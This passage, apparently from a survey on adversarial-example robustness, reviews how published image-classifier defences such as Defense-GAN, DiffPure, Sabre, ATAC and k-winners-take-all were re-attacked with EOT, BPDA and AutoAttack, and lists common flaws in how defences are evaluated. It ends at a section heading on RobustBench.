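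The random resizing defence enlarges an ImageNet picture by a random amount and pads its edges with black to a width of 331 pixels, which gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers had tried an attack on a small fixed set of these and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) does not require trying them all, because it draws a fresh sample at each step. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws, and still reduced accuracy to zero.

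Another of the nine defences randomly set some of the network's internal values to zero. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step based on a single random draw. An attack that took many steps, averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, and fixed a numerical fault reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run a network many times in a loop and feed each result into the next round. A gradient computed through the loop may shrink or grow at every round until it is little help to an attacker. After 100 rounds, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth each time is down to about 0.00003 of its original size, and one that grows by a tenth each time is nearly 14,000 times as large.

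Defense-GAN, a defence tested on MNIST, uses a generator that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image, it runs a loop that searches for the z whose picture is closest to the image, then classifies that picture instead. Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by searching directly for a z whose picture looks like the original but gets the wrong label. They always found one, and the change to the image was less than one and a half times as large as the change needed to fool an undefended classifier.

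These pictures would fool a perfect version of Defense-GAN because it would leave them unchanged. The real version searches imprecisely and alters them, which often removes the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy, so Defense-GAN is the one defence of the seven that was only partly broken. Its remaining robustness seems to come from the imprecise search, since the principle behind the defence offers no protection.

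### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

1. Attacks with one step do better than attacks with many.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. An attacker with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
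5. A larger budget does not bring more successes.

None of these should happen if the white-box attack is working well. Sometimes the designers' own results already included one of these signs. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, a transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

A later defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every picture grey, so accuracy should have fallen to 10%, the rate expected from guessing. The designers saw that accuracy fell as the budget grew and misread this as evidence that the defence was not masking gradients.

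Athalye and colleagues warned that their checklist for gradient obfuscation might not cover every case, but designers of randomised defences began to treat it as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that Parametric Noise Injection obfuscates gradients even though it had passed all five tests in the paper that introduced it. This defence adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how much to add.

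Popovic and colleagues trained versions of one network with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them with 10-step PGD. For the EOT attack, they averaged 25 gradients at each step. The results are for a budget of 4/255 and one form of the noise.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | not needed |
| With noise | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

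PGD with averaging shows that the noise removes more than six points of robustness, whereas ordinary PGD makes it appear to add almost ten. The same reversal occurred in all 16 comparisons, across two kinds of network, two budgets and several ways of adding the noise. Clean accuracy rose every time, so the noise seems to have undone part of the effect of adversarial training.

The second warning sign is unreliable for randomised defences because noise weakens both kinds of attack it compares. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks, which rely only on the model's outputs, also do badly against randomised models. These attacks may then succeed less often than PGD, as they would against a sound defence. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the tests but acknowledge that the tests may still miss some cases.

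### The 2019 checklist

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues is much longer but no more conclusive. Some of the strongest defences known in 2019, including adversarial training with PGD, did not meet every item. Each item is there because it would have exposed a flaw in at least a few real evaluations. Several help a tester find out whether the attack or the defence is responsible for a good result:

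- Double the number of attack steps. If more images fail, the attack had not finished. Black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries per image.
- Fix a randomised defence to one random choice. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.
- Remove the part of the defence that is supposed to provide the robustness. If the model still seems robust, something else is interfering with the attack.
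- Try a newly invented attack on a model that is known to be weak, because it is easy to design an attack that never works on anything.

Testers should also score several attacks together, image by image. Suppose two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, with only 10 images in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they break 70 images. The correct figure is 30%, because a real attacker can use whichever method works.

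Designers should also compare a new defence with the corrected figures for older ones. If an older defence was first reported at 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

Almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, investigated whether the defences themselves had improved. They chose thirteen from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counts only three papers among the thirteen whose authors had not seriously tried to break their own defence.

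The team weakened all thirteen. The table shows five of them, all tested on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget.

| Defence | Budget | Claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
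| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The team needed no new techniques, unlike in 2018. Ensemble diversity, for example, trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels so that one change is less likely to fool them all. Its designers had tested it with only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and running the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%. Another existing attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to zero.

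The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately masks its gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept and make the loss jump. The gradient describes only the tiny flat region between two jumps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged it over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall direction in which the loss increases. This method is much like EOT, although the defence is not random.

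Asymmetrical adversarial training was the defence that gave them the most trouble. They wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The defence trains a separate detector for each label. In one version, the classifier picks the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if even that score is low. In their own attack, the designers tried to raise the highest score among the wrong labels. Suppose the detectors score a picture of a cat 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". A change that raises the scores to 7 and 5 counts as progress in this attack because the "dog" score has risen, but the classifier still answers "cat".

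For each wrong label, Tramèr and colleagues raised that label's score relative to the highest score among the others, then kept the best result across all the wrong labels. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, below the accuracy that ordinary adversarial training achieves. The designers had used a reasonable attack, but achieving its objective did not guarantee a wrong answer.

A similar mistake affected a detector called The Odds are Odd, which adds random noise to an image and measures how the scores change. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. It caught standard attacks because they made the network either unusually confident or unusually sensitive to noise. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector flagged only 17% of these images, and none after the team added EOT.

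Adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness that remained. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, scored only 1.4 points higher than the same adversarially trained model without blending, and a longer attack might well have closed that gap. ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the picture, was also combined with adversarial training. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 32% when re-attacked, while adversarial training alone gave the same network over 40%. As with thermometer encoding, adversarial training was less effective because the attack used in training was too weak for the combined defence.

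ME-Net did provide slight robustness, apparently because its network was trained on damaged pictures. Without adversarial training, it kept 15% accuracy under attack, and Tramèr and colleagues could not get its classifier below 10% even with the reconstruction step removed. They claim only that the designers' tests had not shown the broken defences to work, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

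### Why better tests did not help more

Many designers had copied an adaptive attack from earlier work without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers partly contributed to this, because they usually presented the attack that worked without explaining how the researchers found it. Their own paper therefore describes their first guesses and failed attempts. They also warn against using the paper's attacks as templates, since for any attack somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. For instance, a designer can round a network's final scores very finely, which makes every gradient zero but barely affects the answers.

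The team concludes that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack had already been tested on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two of these that the team broke completely. Many of the others were detectors or had other features that kept AutoAttack from running on them directly.

Carlini was more worried that defences kept failing for the same reason as in 2018. They made gradients hard to follow, though their designers argued at length that they did not. He blamed the difficulty of the tests, a shortage of expert reviewers and poor incentives. Each major conference was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, so some were bound to reach reviewers who could not judge the attacks. A designer who had spent six months on a defence also had little reason to break it, because conferences rarely published negative results. He added that reviewers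 favoured sweeping claims over modest ones, which encouraged designers to claim robustness in every threat model.

### How far the results can be trusted

Across the 2018 and 2020 studies, attackers showed that 20 of 22 defences were less robust than claimed. This strongly supports the premise that designers miss weaknesses in their own work. However, 2 in 22 is not a reliable estimate of the share of defences that are sound, because attackers may choose defences that look breakable and have little to publish if they fail.

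That bias is probably small in the 2018 study, because it covered every eligible defence at one conference. The 2020 team chose defences that, according to Carlini, "looked interesting". But it wanted a variety of ideas, and when it expected several defences to fail in the same way, it took only one. It also reported on every defence it selected. The team suspected from the start that ME-Net would fail, because similar defences had, but at first it expected asymmetrical adversarial training to hold up. Both studies covered only peer-reviewed papers. Carlini says that many unpublished defences have obvious flaws, so the failure rate among all proposals may be even higher.

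Rebuilding a defence can introduce errors that make it look weaker than it was. Complete code was available for only four of the nine ICLR defences, and the attackers used a newer generative model in their version of PixelDefend. The risk was smaller in 2020, when the team had the designers' code for all thirteen defences. The team also contacted the designers before publishing, and the designers of twelve defences confirmed the results.

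The count of broken defences also combines very different results. Tramèr and colleagues call a defence circumvented if they can substantially reduce its claimed accuracy, so their total includes one that fell from 50.0% to 0.16% and another that fell from 57% to 43.9%. The first was useless, while the second was an ordinary adversarially trained model with an addition that did almost nothing.

Surviving a re-attack is weak evidence of robustness, partly because the same few people carried out much of this work. Carlini took part in all three of the larger studies, so a defence could survive only because it resists the methods he and his colleagues prefer. Tramèr and colleagues give reasons to think that 37% is close to the true figure for asymmetrical adversarial training. The defence is simple and shows no sign of masked gradients, and doubling the attack steps and using ten random starts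 lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. However, these checks repeat the same attack with more effort and would not reveal a weakness that only a different attack could expose.

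## Test-time defences re-attacked since 2021

A test-time defence does extra computation on each image as it arrives, to clean up the image (purification) or adjust the classifier to it. Designers like this approach because it can protect an existing classifier without retraining it, and might stop attacks that nobody foresaw. But the extra computation also makes attacks harder to run, so it is hard to tell a robust defence from a badly tested one.

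### Comparing a defence with its own classifier

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-attacked nine of these defences on CIFAR-10. They also attacked each defence's classifier alone to measure how much robustness the test-time computation added. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the nine at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and how much longer each defence takes to run than its classifier alone.

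| Defence | Claimed | Measured | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, which tries to settle the image's internal features at a stable point | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Purification with added random noise | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Purification with a hand-designed objective | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purifier trained jointly with the classifier | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
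| Purification with a self-supervised objective | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ADP, which removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All nine defences were less robust than claimed. Four reduced the robustness of an already robust classifier by 1 to 5.5 percentage points, and a fifth made no difference. The other four were applied to classifiers with little or no robustness, and only ADP added more than six points.

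The original evaluation of SODEF misused AutoAttack, a standard attack tool. It ran AutoAttack on the underlying classifier and then tested SODEF on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and the classifier was fairly robust, so most of those images were unaltered. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% in a repeat of this test, but fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues altered every image to raise the loss.

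Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, independently supported the ADP result, measuring 33.5% at the same budget. ADP therefore seems to provide some robustness of its own, and it works much like the diffusion models that designers tried next.

### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise a little at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used one as a defence called DiffPure.

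1. Shrink the values of the arriving image x slightly and add random noise z, which gives √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. The number α is 1 for no noise and approaches 0 as the noise takes over.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the noise in the result, and remove a little of it.
3. Repeat step 2, usually dozens of times, until the picture is clean.
4. Give the picture to an ordinary classifier.

The added noise should mask the attacker's change, and the diffusion model should then restore the picture without it. Nie and colleagues prove that attacked and unattacked images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. But too much noise also destroys the picture's content, and *DiffAttack* (2023), which describes an attack on these purifiers, reports that a moderate amount gives the best robust accuracy.

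Suppose α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models. The noise has a typical size of 0.32 per value, while a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by only about 0.06 after the shrinking. The noise is about five times as large per value, but the attacker's changes work together while random noise mostly cancels out. Along the direction of the attack, the 3,072 changes in a CIFAR-10 image add up to a length of about 3.3 (0.06 × √3,072), against typical noise of 0.32. The noise hides the attack from a viewer without erasing it, so the defence relies largely on the denoiser to remove it, and the denoiser is itself a neural network that an attacker can mislead.

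Nie and colleagues reported that their defence had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training under AutoAttack, by up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. They reported an advantage of up to 36 points against types of attack that the adversarially trained networks had not been trained on.

### Computing the gradient

To compute the gradient of the whole defence, an attacker has to work back through every denoising step. This normally requires storing the intermediate results of each step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes.

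To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate results by solving a second equation backwards from the final picture. However, numerical errors can spoil the resulting gradient. Lee and Kim instead removed the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and stored all the intermediate results. This gives the gradient of a slightly different defence, but it guided attacks much better. Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 in several ways at a budget of 8/255.

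| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA, which skips the purifier when computing gradients | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT, using the adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, using fewer denoising steps | 46.8% |

BPDA broke PixelDefend, an earlier purifier, but it approximates gradients poorly for a defence that changes the picture over many steps. AutoAttack also did worse than PGD with averaged gradients (EOT), probably because its standard version is not designed for randomised defences.

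Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) returned to using the exact gradient in *DiffBreak*. Their program stores only the picture after each denoising step and recalculates everything else during the backward pass. Other attackers had tried this, but Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier code. In some of it, a rounding error could make the denoiser run at slightly different noise levels on the forward and backward passes.

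With the corrected gradient, DiffPure had 48.1% robust accuracy when the testers purified each attacked image once. Kassis and colleagues compare this with a published figure of 62.1%, but it is slightly higher than Lee and Kim's 46.8%. These last two results roughly agree, given that the tests used different attacks and samples of only 256 and 512 images.

### Scoring a random defence

The larger drop in *DiffBreak* came from a change in scoring. DiffPure draws new noise on each run, so it may classify the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out in *DiffHammer* that a single run understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit an image.

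Suppose DiffPure labels an altered image correctly in 90% of runs. A test with one run will probably count the image as safe. An attacker who submits it ten times will get at least one wrong answer about 65% of the time, because the chance of ten correct answers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the defender runs DiffPure ten times and takes a majority vote, the answer will almost always be right.

Kassis and colleagues attacked the purifier DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and scored it in two ways. Robust accuracy was 17.2% when a single wrong answer in ten counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.5% by majority vote. On unaltered images, the same two methods gave 89.1% and 91.0%, so the purifier's random mistakes explain very little of the drop to 17.2%.

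The score that matters depends on the system. A spammer can usually try again, while a login system may block a user after several failures. A majority vote protects against retries but multiplies the computation needed for an already slow defence.

Better gradients made a far greater difference to MimicDiffusion, a later purifier that generates a new image from pure noise, using the input image only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.7% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues found that the original evaluation had left out the gradient through the guidance, the only route by which the input image affects the result. When they included it, accuracy fell to 25.8% by majority vote, and to 2.7% when a single wrong answer in 128 runs counted as a failure.

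They also designed an attack that defeats the majority vote. It passes the picture through a chain of filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, and adjusts the filters until the classifier fails. The changes are smooth and spread over large areas, so the purifier's noise masks them less easily than it masks pixel-level changes. The attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet.

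The success of this attack is strong evidence against Nie and colleagues' claim that DiffPure could resist unforeseen attacks. It does not refute DiffPure's ℓ∞ results, because the attack limits an estimate of how different the pictures look to a person, rather than the change to each pixel. It also does not show a weakness specific to purification, since DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier fell to 0.8%.

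### What remains, and how defenders have replied

DiffPure still provides some robustness at the budget its designers chose, keeping roughly 40–50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at least against an attacker who cannot keep resubmitting images. Adversarially trained networks of the same size scored about 65% in Lee and Kim's comparison, and the best now reach about 75%.

Lee and Kim also improved the defence by purifying each image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and combining the results of ten such runs. This version scored 55.8% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it scored 42.2% at 4/255, while the best adversarially trained network of the same design in their comparison scored 39.1%. That is the most favourable result for purification, but the ImageNet attack used only 20 steps and approximate gradients, so the true figure may be lower. Larger and newer adversarially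 trained networks have since passed 59%.

Other defenders have accepted that the early tests were too weak. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a new diffusion model for purification, calls the earlier evaluations of DiffPure insufficient and tests with PGD using full gradients, many steps and many random draws. *TARO* (2026) responds to the smooth-change attack. It confirms that a standard diffusion purifier falls to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack and reports that its own purifier stays substantially more robust. TARO's purifier also held up against adversarial images computed on the standard purifier, but this is a transfer attack, which is an easier test. These are the designers' own results, and the record of earlier purifiers is a good reason to wait for outside attacks before relying on the new ones.

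### An ensemble and two corrections for CLIP

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence in which the classifier takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of its internal layers. Attacks on it produced changes that visibly resembled the wrong class, which suggested that it classified images more as people do. Later that year, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Florian Tramèr found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques reduced the defence's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

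Designers have also built test-time defences for CLIP, as an alternative to adversarial training that needs less compute. CLIP converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and outputs the closest match.

Test-time counterattacks (TTC) use an attack as a defence. They alter the input image to push its embedding as far as possible from its starting point, in the hope of moving it out of the region where an attacker put it. Su and Balogh (2025) point out in *ATAC* that this may not move the embedding towards the right label. Their method compares the image's embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences point in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and corrects the embedding along that direction.

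Against PGD at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.9% robust accuracy over 13 datasets, compared with 19.7% for TTC and 0.1% for plain CLIP. But ATAC's clean accuracy was only 60.2%. An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack can't be higher than clean accuracy. ATAC scored higher under PGD because the attack's changes to the images helped it classify them correctly.

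Su and Balogh found a likely cause of ATAC's high accuracy against PGD. PGD pushes the embedding directly away from the correct label, which reveals where that label is, so ATAC can reverse the push. When they made PGD aim for a particular wrong label instead, ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets fell from 81.4% to 35.4%.

Su and Balogh then designed adaptive attacks on both defences. The more effective attack on ATAC triggers the correction and chooses the image so that the corrected embedding is still wrong. On a second set of six datasets, ATAC's robust accuracy fell from 76.7% under PGD to 7.2% under adaptive attack, and TTC's fell from 16.5% to 1.3% under an attack designed for it. They describe ATAC's remaining robustness as nontrivial, but 7.2% is an upper bound on that robustness, obtained from attacks by the defence's own designers. To their credit, they published it alongside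 the much higher PGD result.

### The grey-image bound

Su and Balogh also tried PGD with a budget of 127.5/255, half the range of pixel values, and ATAC's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 98.3%. No classifier could be that robust at this budget, and they used the result to test their explanation, not to claim robustness.

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 0.5 lets the attacker change any pixel to 0.5, even a black one (0) or a white one (1), because no value is more than 0.5 away. The attacker can therefore turn every image in the test set into the same flat grey picture.

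A classifier that always receives the same picture can only repeat one answer or guess at random. If it always answers "3", it is right only about the threes, which are 10% of the images when there are ten equally common classes. Random guessing does no better on average. With k equally common classes, the highest expected accuracy is 1/k.

The bound holds for any model and any defence, and the attack needs no gradients or queries. A person could not label the grey picture either, so the bound does not measure useful robustness, but it is valuable for checking a paper's reported accuracy. As Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, a claimed accuracy much above 10% at this budget on a ten-class dataset can only come from a mistake in the evaluation.

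### Sabre

Carlini was writing about Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras. Sabre filters and reconstructs each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the work for 2024. Diallo and Patras reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. They also reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5, and higher accuracy on a set of speech recordings under attack than without one.

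Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced Sabre's results to the code for the attack. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, but the designers had wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced its gradient with a much worse one. When Carlini changed one line to remove the wrapper, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy fell below 5%, and to 0% when he increased the attack from 7 steps to 100.

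The designers acknowledged the result and released a version that first rounded the pixel values, to 0 or 1 for MNIST and to one decimal place for CIFAR-10. They said they had always intended this step but left it out of the paper as an unimportant detail. They used a smooth version of rounding to keep the defence differentiable, but its slope was negative almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini again changed one line, this time to add a BPDA wrapper. The attack then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although he had to train that model himself from the designers' code.

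On MNIST the same attack succeeded 21% of the time. Earlier work had reported a 13% success rate against rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seemed to weaken the defence.

The second repair, in late May 2024, changed about 300 lines of code and came with a trained CIFAR-10 model. It rounded values again, this time inside the network that reconstructs the image. The rounding made the gradient zero everywhere, so the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini removed the rounding line while computing the attack, restored it for the final test, and measured 0% robust accuracy.

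A third repair, on 4 June, removed all the rounding. The designers said this version matched their original experiments, though they had earlier told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of the defence. Ordinary PGD now raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the sign of each step, and accuracy fell to 4%. He sent the designers the altered images but reports that they were unwilling to check them.

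Carlini published the reply from Sabre's designers to an early draft of his criticisms. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and considered attacks designed for Sabre to be future work. They said attacked inputs did better because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise. They accepted the grey-image argument in theory but said an attack method might not find such changes. They also ruled out gradient-free attacks because their threat model covered only attackers who use gradients.

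The last two replies fail because an attacker doesn't have to search for a grey picture, and an attacker who can compute gradients can ignore them. The misunderstanding about adaptive attacks may well have been honest, but it left the paper's central claim untested. The reviewers could have spotted the impossible figures without running any code. In 2023, the same conference had accepted another defence paper that reported results for pixel changes of up to 2.5, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

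### Why some defences kept part of their robustness

Many of the defences that stayed above 40% in these tests contained a classifier that was already robust, and the test-time step added nothing. But adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, since Sabre's classifier was adversarially trained too. It seems to have been trained with the defence in place. If so, the faulty gradients would have weakened the adversarial examples used in training as well as those used in testing.

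ADP and DiffPure are different because their classifiers have almost no robustness of their own. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) examines where the protection comes from by giving the attacker the random draws as well as the model. It concludes that the purifiers rely on randomness to avoid the most damaging directions of attack and can do little to remove an attacker's change. It proposes fixing this by training the diffusion model on adversarial changes, although the defence was meant to avoid adversarial training.

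However, randomness alone is not enough. The multi-resolution ensemble added noise and still lost nearly all its robustness, and MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise but did worse than DiffPure. How a defence uses the input image also matters. Lee and Kim tested this on GDMP, a purifier that can pull each denoising step back towards the original image to preserve its content.

| Guidance towards the original image | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
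|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| By pixel difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| By structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness, and guidance by structural similarity removed most of the robustness. Presumably, a purifier that stays close to the input image also keeps more of the attacker's change. BPDA gave almost the same result in all three cases, so a designer who relied on it would have chosen the least robust version.

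Purification can also reduce a classifier's existing robustness. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that scored 69.0% by itself. The combination scored 58.2% with moderate noise and 53.0% with more noise.

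## Standard test suites, leaderboards and AI agents that write attacks

Most re-attacks on published defences came from a few specialists, who studied each defence and wrote code to attack it. If a program could do most of that work, designers could test their own defences properly, and readers could compare defences without waiting for a specialist to test them. Researchers have tried a fixed set of attacks, a leaderboard that admits only certain kinds of defence and, more recently, language models that write the attacks.

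### The four attacks in AutoAttack

PGD depends on choices that a tester can get wrong, mainly the step size and the loss. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the tester has nothing to choose. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
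3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, also aimed at nine labels in turn.
4. Square, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's scores.

The three gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run, and Square makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget, to explore the permitted region. It checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best image so far. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 models, and with cross-entropy loss it beat the best of the six on 32. The exceptions were mainly defences with masked gradients, on which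 a very large fixed step worked better.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Very large scores make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, as they did with defensive distillation. The new loss in AutoAttack, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this. "Logits" is another name for the scores. If z_y is the correct label's score and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the three highest scores in order, then

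DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Suppose the scores for a picture of a cat are 8 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 2 for "horse". The DLR loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 gives −3,000/6,000, which is still −0.5, so the attacker's gradient is unchanged. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss or the gradient either. The attack succeeds when the loss rises above zero, because a wrong label then has the highest score.

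The denominator uses the third-highest score because, with the second-highest, the fraction would be (8 − 5)/(8 − 5). The loss would then be −1 for every correctly classified image, and the attacker would have nothing to increase.

The older Carlini–Wagner loss uses only the difference between the two scores, which changes with their scale, so extreme rescaling could still hide the gradient. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the Carlini–Wagner loss did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

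Aiming an attack at particular wrong labels also makes it stronger. In 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR and ImageNet models, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss did better when aimed at nine wrong labels in turn than when run five times without a target. In the case with the largest difference, the model's accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one.

### Why one attack is not enough

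Each of the four attacks fails badly on at least one defence. The table shows the remaining accuracy under each attack for CIFAR-10 defences by Pang and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues (k-winners-take-all). The last row is adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues. All perturbation budgets are about 8/255.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
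|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

Pang and colleagues' defence would have looked nearly perfect if tested only with cross-entropy. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB failed on every image, while Square, which needs no gradients, did better than any gradient-based attack. But the three gradient-based attacks gave almost the same results against adversarial training, as expected when the gradients are informative.

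Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the others trailed by 59 points or more on at least one model. Square was the strongest on all nine MNIST models.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the designers' figure, which they had obtained with an attack that restarted 180 times and needed far more computation.

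These corrections changed the ranking as well as the figures, so published scores were a poor guide to which defence to build on. The two models with the highest claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 68.7% to 36.5% and from 66.9% to 26.9% under AutoAttack, below the 44.0% of adversarial training from 2017. The model with the third-highest claim, 62.5%, ranked first, at 59.5%.

Even the lower robust accuracies that AutoAttack measures may still be too high, but a proof limits the error for one model. The most robust MNIST model scored 94.0% against AutoAttack, and its designers, who had trained it for certification, proved that its true robust accuracy was at least 93.3%. No future attack within the same perturbation budget can therefore lower the measured figure by more than about 0.6 points.

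Croce and Hein had to change AutoAttack for randomised defences. They averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step, scored each defence over five runs, and did not rely on FAB, which stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness in the classifier can make the attack fail. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random, kept 26.3% accuracy with adversarial training and 18.2% without it. Hand-made attacks published the same year left it with 32% and 15%, so the adapted suite did about as well, although the two teams may not have tested identical models. AutoAttack did much worse against the purifier DiffPure, which Lee and Kim found far less robust under PGD with averaged gradients.

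### RobustBench and its rules of entry

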